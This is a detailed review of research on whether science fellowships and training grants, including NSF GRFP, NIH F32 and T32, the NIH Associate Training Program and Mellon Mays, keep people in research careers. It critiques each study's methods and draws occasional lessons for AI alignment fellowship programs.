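None of these studies found that the fellowship sped students up much. Bartolone and colleagues found no effect on how long graduates took to finish, and concluded that the fellowship prevents some students from dropping out rather than speeding them up. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that it shortened the time to finish by less than two months. In the 2002 evaluation, students and faculty believed that the fellowship shortened the doctorate, but fellows and their peers both took 5.5 years on average. That is a good reason to be wary of alumni surveys that ask how much a program sped people up.

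### Less training, more freedom

Fellows who don't need a research assistant's wages may miss what assistants learn by working on someone else's project, and the NORC survey found some evidence of this. Fellows reported receiving less training in research, teaching, industry and policy than honorable mentions did, and fewer opportunities to take part in research as part of their training. Both effects were about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would put the average fellow at about the 46th percentile of honorable mentions. The program restricted paid work during the fellowship, and fellows were less likely to hold research assistantships. Bartolone and colleagues suggested that the NSF consider loosening these restrictions.

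Fellows had slightly more say over what they worked on. They presented a few more papers at international meetings but published no more journal articles during graduate school. They were also considerably less likely to apply for grants, presumably because they already had money. One respondent who received an honorable mention told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that losing had been a good thing because it forced the respondent to raise funds and become independent. This view was unusual, as only 7% of the 114 people who wrote comments were negative about the program.

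Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that winning the fellowship raised a student's chance of having published with their advisor by 4.2 percentage points. Among 885 students whose advisors had supervised both winners and honorable mentions, the increase was 7.4 points. These results give little support to the fear that independent funding isolates students from their supervisors, though joint papers are an imperfect measure of teaching. A fellow could publish with a busy professor and still learn less day to day than an assistant working nearby.

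### The career after the PhD

The NORC team also asked people who had left graduate school about their work. Fellows were no more likely than honorable mentions to have a job, or to have one related to their graduate field. The estimate for having research and development as a main activity was positive but not statistically significant. Fellows did report more journal articles, conference papers and grants won, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average fellow would rank above about 60% of honorable mentions on each measure. They also reported doing more reviewing and serving on more committees.

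These career results can't tell us whether the fellowship made people more likely to stay in research. Bartolone and colleagues adjusted for each person's highest degree and type of job and, for work activities and output, for whether the job was academic. The fellowship can change all of these. Suppose it keeps a student from dropping out, and that student becomes a professor and writes 20 papers. The adjusted analysis compares the new professor with other professors, so it leaves out the fellowship's role in the student becoming a professor at all. The results are closer to a comparison between fellows and honorable mentions who ended up in similar jobs.

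The 2021 study gives a cleaner answer, though only for the first job after graduate school:

| First job | Effect of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any research position | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Postdoctoral position | +5.7 |
| Academic research position | +4.3 |
| Tenure-track post | −1.0 (not significant) |

About 86% of people in both groups went into research. Winning seems to have moved some of them into universities from research elsewhere, without increasing the share who do research. That shift helps a funder who wants more academic scientists, but not one who cares equally about research in companies, nonprofits and universities. A postdoc is also a temporary job, and many people leave research when it ends.

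Winners published more than people who received honorable mentions, averaging 5.9 papers compared with 4.6 from five years before the award to ten years after it. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared how each person's record changed after the award and found that winners' advantage was about 0.6 of a paper, averaged over the ten years. Winners' papers also received about 4.5 more citations each within five years of publication, and their co-author networks grew by about a fifth more.

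Their preferred measure of output is less useful than a plain count of papers. They divide a person's papers by the total number of authors on those papers, to allow for fields where large teams are normal. Ten papers with four authors each then score 10/40, or 0.25, the same as a single paper with four authors. The measure mostly reflects whether someone has published at all and how large the teams were.

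The comparison over time, a difference-in-differences design, is also weaker than it looks. Before the award, the two groups' publication records were flat and parallel, but only about 7% of these people had published anything. The design can't correct for a difference in ability that only starts to show in the third year of a doctorate, which is about when the groups' publication rates began to diverge.

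### Who gained the most?

In the life sciences, *The Effect of R&D Investment on Graduate Student Productivity* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Ross, 2018) used the same kind of design to compare award winners with honorable mentions in a sample of 562 students. Ten years after the award, winners had produced about two-thirds of a paper more than honorable mentions. That is a modest gain for three years of support, and it came mainly from students who had published nothing before they applied.

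This matters for selection because panels tend to like applicants with publications. A student who already has a paper has probably found a good laboratory and a supervisor who helps students publish, and may have less to gain from a fellowship. If that explains the pattern, a program that chooses applicants by their record will have impressive alumni but only a small effect on them. One study of one field isn't enough to base an admissions policy on, but an alignment program could check its own applicants for the same pattern.

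The 2021 study seems to back this up, but its test is flawed. Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that winning did not increase the number of papers by the most productive students, and concluded that the effect comes from average students. They defined the most productive students as the top 10% by publications over the whole period, including the ten years after the award. Winning may have put some fellows into that group, which includes 12% of winners and 7% of honorable mentions. Comparing people who all ended up publishing a lot hides any effect the award had on getting them there. A sound test would group students by what they had done before they applied, as the life science study did.

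The fellowship's effects may have differed by sex. *Gender discrepancies in publication productivity of high-performing life science graduate students* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and Eyer, 2019) found that men in the life sciences published more after winning, but found no sign of an effect for women. *Funding for the Future* (Graddy-Reed and Lanahan, 2018) gives this as one reason the overall effect in the life sciences is so small. The NORC completion rates show a similar pattern across all fields. Among men, 84.7% of Quality Group 2 fellows finished a PhD, compared with 77.6% of honorable mentions. Among women, the rates were 79.6% and 78.6%.

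But when Bartolone and colleagues formally tested for differences between women and men, they found only one, in patent applications during graduate school, and it favoured women. The raw gap in completion could also come from selection, since sex evidently influenced who won within Quality Group 2. It is too early to conclude that fellowships do nothing for women. The life science result is worth testing in other fields, because an average effect can hide a group the program doesn't help.

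### Money or prestige?

A GRFP award brings money and a line on a CV that professors recognise. A funder would like to know which of these accounts for the award's effects, because prestige costs little to provide. Graddy-Reed and colleagues say they can't separate the two.

In 1993 the psychologists Gretchen Chapman and Clark McCauley examined whether the fellowship's prestige led winners to achieve more, as it might if they and others came to expect it. They compared winners with non-winners among Quality Group 2 applicants from 1967 to 1976. Besides PhD completion, they looked at later outcomes such as faculty posts, posts in highly rated departments, and whether people applied for and won federal research grants. In their summary of this work, Bartolone and colleagues credit the award with more PhDs across most fields but not with better later outcomes.

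Money explains that pattern better than prestige does. The stipend ends after three years, but the honour stays on the CV, so any effect of prestige should appear when hiring committees and grant reviewers read it. The NORC finding that later fellows won more grants supports the prestige explanation, though it could equally reflect skills or publications that fellows gained with the money. Comparing fellows with honorable mentions also understates any effect of prestige, because an honorable mention carries some prestige too.

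Winners who turned the fellowship down are not a good test of what the money did, even though they won the honour without taking the stipend. About 12% of the 1994–1998 winners in the NORC survey declined. When the survey team asked recent winners why they had declined, most had received another fellowship with a higher stipend.

### A change in the number of awards

Recent changes in the number of awards have created better conditions for a study than had existed for decades. In 2025 the NSF cut its initial round of offers to 1,000, about half the usual number. In 2026 it made a record 2,599 awards, weighted towards AI and quantum science. Many people who received an honorable mention in 2025 would have won with the same application a year earlier or later. If the NSF gave researchers the panels' ratings, they could compare applicants with equal ratings who won or lost because of the year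 they applied. That would remove much of the doubt about how the NSF chooses within Quality Group 2.

The comparison could mislead because universities were also cutting doctoral places in 2025, so losing that year may have hurt more than usual. Some of those who lost may also have won on a second attempt. If the tilt towards AI gave equally rated applicants in AI and biology different odds in 2026, researchers could compare the two fields before and after the change, provided they also allowed for the pull of AI salaries. They could find out within a year or two whether applicants who received honorable mentions in 2025 started a doctorate, but completion rates won't be known until the mid-2030s.

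## Do NIH fellowships and training grants keep people in research?

The GRFP studies mostly cover the doctorate and the years just after it, so they provide little evidence about who goes on to lead research. NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research in the United States, keeps records that cover a longer part of researchers' careers. Economists have used these records to check whether successful and unsuccessful applicants for postdoctoral fellowships later ran their own research projects.

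Most of this work concerns the F32, a fellowship for people who have just finished a doctorate. It provides a stipend for up to three years and a payment to the host institution. A typical fellowship lasts two years and costs NIH about $120,000. Applicants propose a project and must already have a sponsor, a senior scientist who will mentor them. A T32 training grant funds positions at a university for doctoral students or postdocs. In 2008 NIH spent about $751 million on training awards for 16,370 people, of whom 1,487 held an F32.

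The usual measure of later success is whether someone wins an R01, a renewable grant of up to five years for a specific research project. It covers a laboratory's salaries and equipment, and biomedical scientists treat winning one as the start of an independent career.

Applicants who don't get an F32 often become postdocs anyway. They can work on the sponsor's grant, take a T32 place, find foundation money or apply again, though some leave academic research. An F32 therefore often changes who pays a postdoc and how freely the postdoc can choose a project, rather than where the postdoc works. The NIH Associate Training Program, which brought young physicians into NIH's own laboratories, changed much more. The studies below measure the value of an F32 over what applicants would do without one.

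### From priority score to publications

In the years these studies cover, outside scientists graded each application from 1 to 5, with 1 the best, and NIH averaged the grades and multiplied by 100 to get a priority score between 100 and 500. Each of NIH's institutes has its own budget and, in principle, funds the applications with the best scores first until the money runs out. Nobody knows the cutoff until the reviewers have scored every application, so it is hard to give a favoured application a score just good enough to be funded.

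Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used this system to study people who applied between 1980 and 2000. For each institute and year, they found the score of the last application that would have been funded if the institute had gone strictly in order of score, then measured how far each applicant was from that cutoff. Because they had to find publications by surname and first initial, they kept only applicants with uncommon surnames, which left 13,462 F32 applications.

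Institutes funded some applications out of order, and some winners turned the fellowship down, so being on the right side of the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of holding a fellowship by only 34 percentage points, after controlling for the score. Jacob and Lefgren therefore used the cutoff as an instrumental variable (a fuzzy regression discontinuity). They estimated that a fellowship added 0.86 papers over five years, which corresponds to about 0.29 extra papers for applicants on the right side of the cutoff, divided by 0.34.

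Unsuccessful applicants published 4.56 papers on average, so the increase is about 19%. The published version of the fellowship study, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), rounds the increase to one paper, or 20%.

Selection seems to have had little influence on the number of papers. In a simple comparison, fellows published 0.83 more papers, and adjusting for score and background reduced that lead to 0.67, which is not statistically different from 0.86. Selection mattered much more for citations, where the same adjustment cut fellows' lead from nearly 40 to five. For the F32, Jacob and Lefgren also found no sign that applicants' earlier publications jumped at the cutoff, which would have cast doubt on the design.

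The lead in publications does not seem to have closed with time. In years six to ten after the application, the estimated gain was 1.2 papers on a base of 5.8. If the fellowship had only brought papers forward, the rejected applicants should have been catching up by then. The estimate is some evidence against that explanation, but it is too imprecise to rule it out.

The F32 fellowship raised the chance of publishing at least one paper in five years by 11%, and of publishing five or more by 23%. Jacob and Lefgren take this as evidence that the fellowship helps some people who would otherwise have left research to build a career in it. That is a reasonable reading, but publication counts can miss people who stay in research, since a scientist who moves to a drug company may do research for decades and publish little of it. Jacob and Lefgren found no increase in the NIH money that fellows received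 six to ten years later.

They also found a larger effect on publications in the social sciences than in biology or the physical sciences, and suggest that a postdoc is more likely to lead a young social scientist into research. If the reason is that rejected biologists can more easily find another postdoc, fellowships should matter most in fields with few other places to train. But social scientists made up only a few percent of applicants, and this was one of many subgroup comparisons.

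### Where rejected applicants find money

Jacob and Lefgren also applied their method to 54,742 applications for the much larger R01 grants. The average award was $1.7 million, but winning one added only an estimated 0.85 papers over five years, on a base of 14.5. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about one paper to a gain of nearly three. The estimate may be too low, because researchers who narrowly won had published less before applying than comparable researchers who lost. But even a simple adjusted comparison, which is probably too high, gives only 1.18 papers.

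Money could have little effect on these researchers, or the rejected applicants could have found money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren argue that the second should happen when there are many funders who can all see how good each researcher is and what other money the researcher has, and who all want to put money where it will produce the most. If NIH turns down a good project, another funder will pay for it. Funded and rejected applicants then end up with similar budgets, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about the value of research money. Economists call this crowd-out, because NIH's grant takes the place of money that would have come from someone else.

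To test the crowd-out explanation, they sampled about 500 R01 applicants and read the acknowledgements in two papers by each. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were less likely to list NIH but no less likely to list at least one source, and the total number of sources did not differ significantly. These results fit the explanation, but the test can't detect projects that were abandoned for lack of money, because those projects produced no papers. The only direct measure of money from another funder gives weaker support. An R01 reduced a researcher's funding from the National Science Foundation by only $22,000 over five years.

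The economist Margaret Blume-Kohout estimates that each extra dollar of federal life science funding led American universities to receive 33 cents more from other sources. This doesn't contradict Jacob and Lefgren, because rejected researchers can find other support even if total funding grows with federal spending. But her estimate makes it less likely that NIH's spending as a whole merely replaces what others would have spent.

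Jacob and Lefgren tested crowd-out only for R01s, but something similar probably happens with fellowships. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled NIH's budget, which created many postdoctoral posts on research grants. New F32 applications fell from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002, then rose again after the doubling ended. Many young scientists seem to regard a post on someone's grant as a good substitute for a fellowship.

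As with the GRFP, F32s can affect the field much more than they affect applicants, because a laboratory whose applicant wins one can spend the grant money it saves on another postdoc. Jacob and Lefgren expect the total effect of F32s to be much larger than their estimate, since the fellowships increase the number of training places.

### How many fellows went on to win an R01?

Winning an R01 grant is a stricter test of a lasting career than having a research job, which is a weak sign if the job is temporary. After the government decided in 1997 to increase NIH's funding, postdocs spent longer as postdocs but showed no significant overall change in productivity, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (2015).

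In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) studied 14,276 people who applied for an F32 between 1996 and 2008. They left out the applications with the worst scores because NIH funded almost none of them. Using records up to 2015, they looked for NIH grants that began at least four years after the application. Among the 9,276 people who got the fellowship, 20.4% later won an R01, compared with 12.2% of the 5,000 who didn't. After matching fellows with similar non-fellows, they estimated that the F32 raised the chance of later winning any NIH research grant by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

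If a fellowship raises the chance of holding an R01 by 6.1 percentage points, it takes about 16 fellowships (1/0.061) to produce one additional R01 holder among the applicants. If the effect is 4.6 points, it takes about 22. At $120,000 per fellowship, each additional holder costs $2 million to $2.6 million. The net cost is lower, because NIH would have supported many of the same people through their sponsors' grants.

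The published version, *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023), lowers the range for an R01 to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, or 22 to 38 fellowships per additional holder. The estimate depends heavily on how the matching treats the priority score:

| Characteristics used to match fellows with non-fellows | Increase in the chance of an R01 (points) | Fellowships per additional R01 holder |
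|---|---|---|
| None (raw difference) | 8.2 | 12 |
| Background, institute and funding round, without the score | 4.8–6.0 | 17–21 |
| Score, background, institute and funding round | 4.6 | 22 |
| Score, institute and funding round | 3.4 | 29 |
| Score only | 2.6 | 38 |

Matching on more characteristics gives a larger effect than matching on the score alone, probably because finding someone of the same age, sex, degree and field requires accepting a looser match on the score. Fellows' scores averaged 162 and non-fellows' 194, so loose matches will tend to pair a fellow with someone the reviewers rated worse. The larger estimates therefore probably still contain some selection effect. When Heggeness and colleagues repeated the score-only match on a smaller and better balanced sample, the increase was only one point, which could easily be chance, although matching on all the characteristics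 in that sample gave 5.1 points.

The researchers argue that hidden differences between fellows and non-fellows should be small, because the institutes could not observe anything the researchers couldn't. But by their own account, institute staff read the whole application and the reviewers' comments, and considered how good the host institution was. The matching data capture this information only to the extent that the score reflects it. If staff used the rest to pick people with better prospects, even the score-only estimate is too high.

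Taken at face value, the two versions together imply that about 20 of every 100 fellows later won an R01, three to six of them because of the fellowship. Even three to six may overstate the gain to the field, because NIH can fund only so many R01s, and if a former fellow wins one, some other applicant probably doesn't. In the terms of the earlier formula, displacement is close to complete for the grants themselves. The F32 may still improve research by making its holders better scientists or by giving NIH more good applicants to choose from. But R01 awards to former fellows can't show that the number of independent researchers went up.

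It also misses research that NIH doesn't fund, including work in companies, at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (a large private funder) and in other people's laboratories. About 58% of fellows and 71% of non-fellows never applied for an NIH research grant, and many of them must have stayed in science. The fellowship made people more likely to apply, and it may have done so by keeping them in research. It may also have drawn them from industrial research into universities, as winning the GRFP seems to have done, or writing a successful F32 proposal may have made them more willing to write another.

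The study's estimated effect may also include people who won an R01 sooner because of the fellowship but would eventually have won one without it. Someone who applied for an F32 in 2008, probably at about 31, had only seven years to win an R01 before the records ended. Splitting the results by year of application would help to separate these people from those who would never have won an R01 without the fellowship.

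### When staff override the scores

Heggeness and colleagues used matching because they thought regression discontinuity was the wrong method for this fellowship. Two of them explain why in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020). They interviewed staff at four institutes and learned that program officers meet to argue for the applications that best suit the institute's priorities, before the director or a delegate makes the final choice. An institute can also shift its budget between rounds, funding more applicants when many are strong and leaving less for the next round.

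Ginther and Heggeness then checked whether funding decisions followed the scores in 701 funding rounds. The institute followed the scores exactly in only 37.5% of the rounds, and those were mostly small, with just 10.7% of the applicants. Fuzzy regression discontinuity allows for some exceptions, but even when they accepted any round in which fewer than 10% of decisions broke the score order, the qualifying rounds covered only 47.9% of the applicants.

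Their list of studies that used the method includes both parts of Jacob and Lefgren's work, and evaluations of Chile's national research fund and other grant programs. However, their evidence covers only the F32, and they say the method works best where staff have little discretion, as with R01s. Their warning therefore applies most directly to the estimate that an F32 adds 0.86 papers.

Exceptions to the order don't in themselves invalidate Jacob and Lefgren's results. Jacob and Lefgren knew about them, and their method compares everyone on one side of the cutoff with everyone on the other, whether or not each person got the fellowship. If staff pass over a well-scored applicant to fund a promising person on the wrong side of the cutoff, the gap in funding between the two sides narrows, but who is on which side doesn't change.

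Flexible budgets are a more serious problem. An institute might plan ten awards but find money for two more because the applicants ranked 11th and 12th looked exceptional. The cutoff would then fall just after two unusually good applicants, and their later success would look like an effect of the fellowship. If this happened often, applicants just inside the cutoff should also have had better publication records before applying than those just outside it. Jacob and Lefgren looked for such a difference and didn't find one, so their estimate is still informative, though it deserves less confidence than one from a strict cutoff. Discretion is also a problem for matching, which can't adjust for what staff knew about applicants if the data don't include it.

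Discretion also created some useful comparisons. Ginther and Heggeness call applicants "skipped" if their scores were good enough but the institute didn't fund them, and "reached" if the institute funded them despite worse scores. They compared these groups with each other and with applicants the institute funded in order, using matching on background but not on score:

| Comparison | What differs | Gap in the chance of a later NIH research grant (points) |
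|---|---|---|
| Funded in order minus skipped | Fellowship | 5.1 |
| Funded in order minus reached | Score | 5.0 |
| Skipped minus reached | Both, in opposite directions | 5.1 |

The last row suggests that selection mattered more than the fellowship, because people with better scores and no F32 did better than people with worse scores who had one. But the rows are inconsistent. If a fellowship and a good score are each worth about five points, skipped and reached applicants should do equally well. The discrepancy could arise because each row comes from a separate match on a different set of people, and matched estimates can easily be several points off.

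Some of the skipped applicants may also have won the fellowship and declined it. Jacob and Lefgren note that people sometimes gave up an F32 for another job. Any who left for good academic posts would make the skipped group look stronger and the fellowship look less useful than it was.

### Why were research assistants likelier to take research jobs?

An NIH taskforce recommended supporting fewer doctoral students through research assistantships and more through traineeships and fellowships. In *Training the scientific workforce*, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) studied the possible effects of this change, using instrumental variables and surveys of departments and new PhDs. When a department received more NIH traineeships and fellowships, its total graduate enrolment rose, especially among women. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013) had similarly found that biomedical enrolment and graduation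 numbers closely follow the number of places NIH funds.

But PhDs who had worked mainly as research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely to take research jobs in the United States than those who had mainly held traineeships or fellowships, according to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*.

That study offers supervision as an explanation. Professors depend on research assistants for their own papers, so they have a strong reason to train them well and check on them often, and less reason to do so for students with outside money. The GRFP evidence only partly supports this explanation, because fellows reported slightly less research training than near-miss applicants but were about as likely to take research jobs. Biomedicine could be different, since so much of its training happens at the laboratory bench.

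Selection could produce the same gap. Professors often hire assistants after seeing them work in the laboratory, while many students receive traineeships near the start of the doctorate, before anyone knows how much they will like research. NIH training awards are also open only to citizens and permanent residents, so most foreign students depend on assistantships, and a research post is one of the more common ways for them to stay in the country. Instrumental variables correct for these differences only if the instrument is valid, which is hard to ensure because departments that win many training grants tend to differ from those that don't.

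Another possible explanation is that the extra students who enrolled are less committed to research than those who would have enrolled anyway. In that case, the share who take research jobs could fall even though the number who do rises.

The effect of new places therefore depends heavily on whether they add to existing ones or replace them. In a hypothetical department, 14 of 20 research assistants (70%) go into research. NIH then pays for ten traineeships, and 60% of trainees go into research. If the department keeps its assistantships and admits ten more students, it produces 20 researchers. If it instead converts ten assistantships into traineeships, and the lower rate is due to weaker supervision, it produces 13, one fewer than before. If the lower rate only reflects who became a trainee, conversion leaves the number at 14.

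There is less evidence on T32 grants for postdocs. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* reports this correlation, but universities choose their trainees and presumably pick people with good prospects, which could explain it. The study also supports T32 programs by citing the NIH fellowship results, which come from the F32. F32 applicants write their own proposals and compete nationally, so those results are weak evidence about T32 places, which universities award.

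The same caution applies to alignment fellowships. An F32 holder proposes a project and brings money to a laboratory that would often have found a post for them anyway. An alignment fellow who joins a mentor's project for three months and produces results the mentor needs for a paper is in some ways closer to a research assistant, even though the program pays the stipend. If supervision explains Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's result, that arrangement may keep more people in research than funding fellows without supervising them.

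## How much do mentors and research surroundings matter?

Most applicants for a GRFP award or an F32 end up in a laboratory with a supervisor whether they win or not, so comparing winners with losers reveals little about what the laboratory and supervisor contribute. Measuring that contribution requires people of similar promise who trained in very different places, and the Vietnam War produced such a group.

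### Doctors avoiding the draft

By the end of the 1960s, the US military was drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Doctors could instead serve in the Public Health Service, including through the NIH Associate Training Program. Associates spent two or three years at NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland, doing research under an NIH scientist, and could take science courses after hours.

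*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) reports that about 21% of eligible men applied in 1963. Anecdotally, the share was near 80% by 1971. The year after the 1973 peace accords, NIH couldn't fill its places. Many wartime applicants evidently wanted to avoid the army more than they wanted to do research, and would otherwise have become practising doctors. In the earlier formula, p0 was low, so the program had plenty of room to change careers.

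NIH screened the written applications, then invited the best applicants to interview and find a laboratory. Researchers believed the records of those who failed at the interview stage were lost until an archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015. Azoulay and colleagues traced the careers of 3,075 men who interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 joined the program and 1,146 did not.

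The men who joined had published more (1.0 papers on average, against 0.6) and more often belonged to a medical honour society (38% against 26%). Azoulay and colleagues corrected for these differences with the same kind of weighting as the NORC evaluation of the GRFP, based on each man's medical school, internship hospital, publications and honours. For most later outcomes, they added weights to account for people who left research straight after training.

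| Outcome | Joined | Did not join | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job mainly research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Last job mainly research | 52% | 30% | +19 points |
| Papers published after training | 78 | 37 | +64% |
| Trainees of their own who won an R01 | 0.76 | 0.21 | +62% |

With an effect of 17 percentage points, it took about six places to produce one more doctor who started out in research. Azoulay and colleagues guess that a place would cost $100,000 a year in 2019 dollars, so with two-year places, each additional researcher would cost about $1.2 million. The gap was as large at the end of these careers as at the beginning, so the program did not mainly bring forward research careers that would have happened anyway. Participants probably displaced only a modest number of other researchers, because American medical schools more than doubled their faculty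 between 1975 and 2005.

### Did NIH train them or choose them?

Interviewers may have noticed enthusiasm or talent that the index cards didn't record. Men who joined had applied to 3.9 NIH institutes on average, compared with 2.9 for those who didn't join, which suggests that they were more enthusiastic. The analysis adjusts for the number of applications, but applicants can show enthusiasm in other ways.

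Still, the interviewers seem to have had little to go on. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose associates and later directed NIH, recalled that very few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place mainly because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a medical school in Houston that had to admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews, and those students did as well as the rest.

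Adjusting for all recorded differences reduced the effect on first jobs only from 21 points to 17. For outcomes such as publications and patents, Azoulay and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect. The gain in publications was also at least as large among the 1,837 applicants with no prior publications. Some selection probably remains in these estimates, but it would have to be very strong to explain them fully.

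It is less clear what the program should be compared with. Men who joined took only about six months longer than the comparison group to start their independent careers, and Azoulay and colleagues infer that the content of the training mattered more than the amount. But they count military service as part of the training period, so some of the comparison group spent part of that period doing ordinary medicine. When they left out 218 men who had gone straight from residency into independent careers, the gain in publications fell from 64% to 48%. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from getting any research training, and the rest from getting it at NIH.

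Men who stayed for three years published 106% more than the comparison group, and those who stayed for two published 49% more. After two years the supervisors knew who was good and presumably encouraged those people to stay, so the difference may not be a benefit of longer training.

The program also seems to have lost some of its effect. Among men who applied in 1973–1975, it still raised the share who started in research by 13.5 points, but the gain in publications was only 15% and could easily be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues think that other institutions had begun to offer good research training. If so, a program's effect can shrink even when its quality stays the same, because rejected applicants can get good training elsewhere. The end of the draft may also have contributed, since doctors who apply when there is no draft are more likely to want a research career anyway.

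### A style of research

NIH's leaders designed its hospital so that patients and laboratories shared each floor, and encouraged scientists to carry questions between the two. To see whether associates adopted this approach, Azoulay and colleagues sorted the associates' later papers by the subject terms that the National Library of Medicine assigns. They classed a paper as translational if it concerned a disease and used laboratory science but did not report a clinical trial.

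Among men who published after training, the program raised the number of basic science papers by 120% and of translational papers by 54%. The 12% rise in other clinical papers was not statistically significant. The papers the associates wrote during training showed a similar pattern.

These results concern the style NIH was known for. Azoulay and colleagues did not match associates to individual mentors, so they can't show that people copied the scientist they worked for. They reasonably doubt that interviewers could have spotted an aptitude for translational research in particular, but laboratory heads could easily have favoured applicants who liked laboratory work. If the effect is real, a program's choice of mentors influences both how many alumni stay in research and what they work on for decades.

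Associates also had more freedom than one might expect of trainees. Christian Anfinsen, an NIH scientist and Nobel laureate, thought they should choose their own problems and not be "servants" in someone else's research. That differs from a research assistantship, and from an alignment fellowship built around a mentor's project. The Bethesda results are therefore stronger evidence for close contact with good scientists than for having one closely direct a trainee's work.

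### Why Mellon Mays showed no effect

The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship also combines money with mentoring. The Mellon Foundation started it in 1988 to bring more students from underrepresented minorities into academic careers. Each participating college chooses about five students a year, usually in their second year. Fellows get stipends, a mentor, seminars on research and graduate school, and later up to $10,000 toward their student loans.

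*An Evaluation of The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's Effect on PhD Production* (Prenovitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) roughly estimates that a quarter of fellows will eventually complete a PhD. The figure was around 4% for minority graduates of the same colleges in years without the program. Some of this sixfold difference may reflect selection, because the colleges chose fellows for their academic promise and interest in an academic career. In a 2007 survey, 67% of current and former fellows said they would have, or might have, aimed for a PhD without the program.

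To avoid this selection effect, Prenovitz and colleagues looked at all minority students at 32 colleges, including those who never held the fellowship. They compared these students' PhD rate at each college before and after it joined the program, allowing for national trends. If the program led more students to earn PhDs, that rate should have risen, however the college picked its fellows.

They found no significant rise, and they report that their 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points, or 0.8 points when larger colleges are given more weight. The 0.8 figure is safer because the 0.4 figure does not match the paper's table, where the unweighted estimate for arts and sciences is a rise of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.8, which would allow a rise of nearly five points.

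Both bounds apply to the PhD rate of all minority students at a college, and fellows are a small part of that group. If a college has 300 minority graduates a year, five of them fellows, and the fellowship raises a fellow's chance of a PhD from 5% to 25%, the college gains one PhD a year. Its overall rate rises by a third of a percentage point, which is within even the tighter bound, so the study could have missed a fivefold increase in fellows' chances.

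Another result shows that factors other than the program affected the estimates. When Prenovitz and colleagues added a comparison college for each participating college, joining the program appeared to cut the PhD rate across all fields by 1.8 percentage points. At a college with 300 graduates a year, that would mean more than five fewer PhDs a year, which a program with five fellows can hardly have caused. The comparison colleges were meant to be similar to the participants, but they included a Bible college and a music conservatory.

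Prenovitz and colleagues also estimated that each fellow a college adds yields 0.01 to 0.02 extra PhDs, which is not significantly different from zero. Taken literally, this estimate means that it takes 50 to 100 fellowships to produce one extra PhD. That would be a damning result, especially since colleges could award more fellowships in years with strong applicants, which should make the program look better than it is.

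However, the estimate comes from a negative binomial model, a method for analysing counts. Its coefficients normally measure proportional changes, and the paper doesn't mention converting them to numbers of PhDs. If they weren't converted, each extra fellow is associated with 1–2% more PhDs. At a college whose minority graduates earn ten PhDs per class, that is 0.1 to 0.2 more PhDs per fellow, which is a large part of the quarter of fellows who finish one.

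The study is therefore weak evidence that mentoring fails, and better evidence that a high completion rate proves little about a program's effect when the program picks students already heading for a PhD. Prenovitz and colleagues advise programs that want to raise the number of PhDs to choose people who might or might not get one otherwise. The military draft had unintentionally brought NIH many such applicants.

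### Good advisers or good students?

A professor whose students do well may have trained them well or attracted good ones. In 2010 the economist Fabian Waldinger separated these explanations by studying mathematics departments in Nazi Germany. The government expelled Jewish professors and those it considered politically unreliable, so some doctoral students lost their teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) summarises his finding that PhD students in the affected departments became less successful. The expulsions removed whole groups of colleagues as well as supervisors, so the finding concerns a department's quality more than one-to-one mentoring.

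Angrist and Diederichs studied about 8,000 people who earned economics-related doctorates at eight elite American universities. Students with at least one adviser in the top tenth for publications published 0.70 more papers in well-cited journals within six years. The publication records of the advisers' previous students were an even better predictor.

Much of this seems to be sorting. If the best students at a school simply choose the most prolific advisers, the school's average output is the same whoever advises whom. Angrist and Diederichs checked whether a school's average rose when its students had more successful advisers. The effect of advisers' own research remained, at 0.16 more papers per student for each additional paper the advisers had averaged in the previous five years. The effect of their previous students' success shrank and was no longer statistically significant. If an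 alignment program ranks mentors by where their past fellows work, the ranking may mostly reflect which fellows they attracted.

Publishing with an adviser was not associated with later output, which is mildly reassuring for students whose mentors are too busy to write papers with them. Larger cohorts also published as much per student as smaller ones, so these schools evidently had enough supervisors for the extra students. Alignment programs are short of mentors, so they can't assume that their larger cohorts would do as well.

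All eight universities are full of active researchers, so comparing them can't show what difference it makes to study at such a place. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) address that question in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, using records of applicants to MIT's economics doctorate, many of whom studied elsewhere. The sample contains 3,766 applicants from most years between 1996 and 2019, usually the 190 to 200 highest-rated each year, according to the study's *Data Appendix* (Angrist, Diederichs and colleagues, 2026).

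MIT's rankings predicted research success very well, and controlling for them substantially reduced the gap between graduates of elite schools and others, but a large gap remained. Graduates of the top eight schools produced 60–75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than graduates of other American schools whom MIT had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar places. Differences among the eight were modest. Neither connections with journal editors nor the influence of fellow students seems to explain the advantage.

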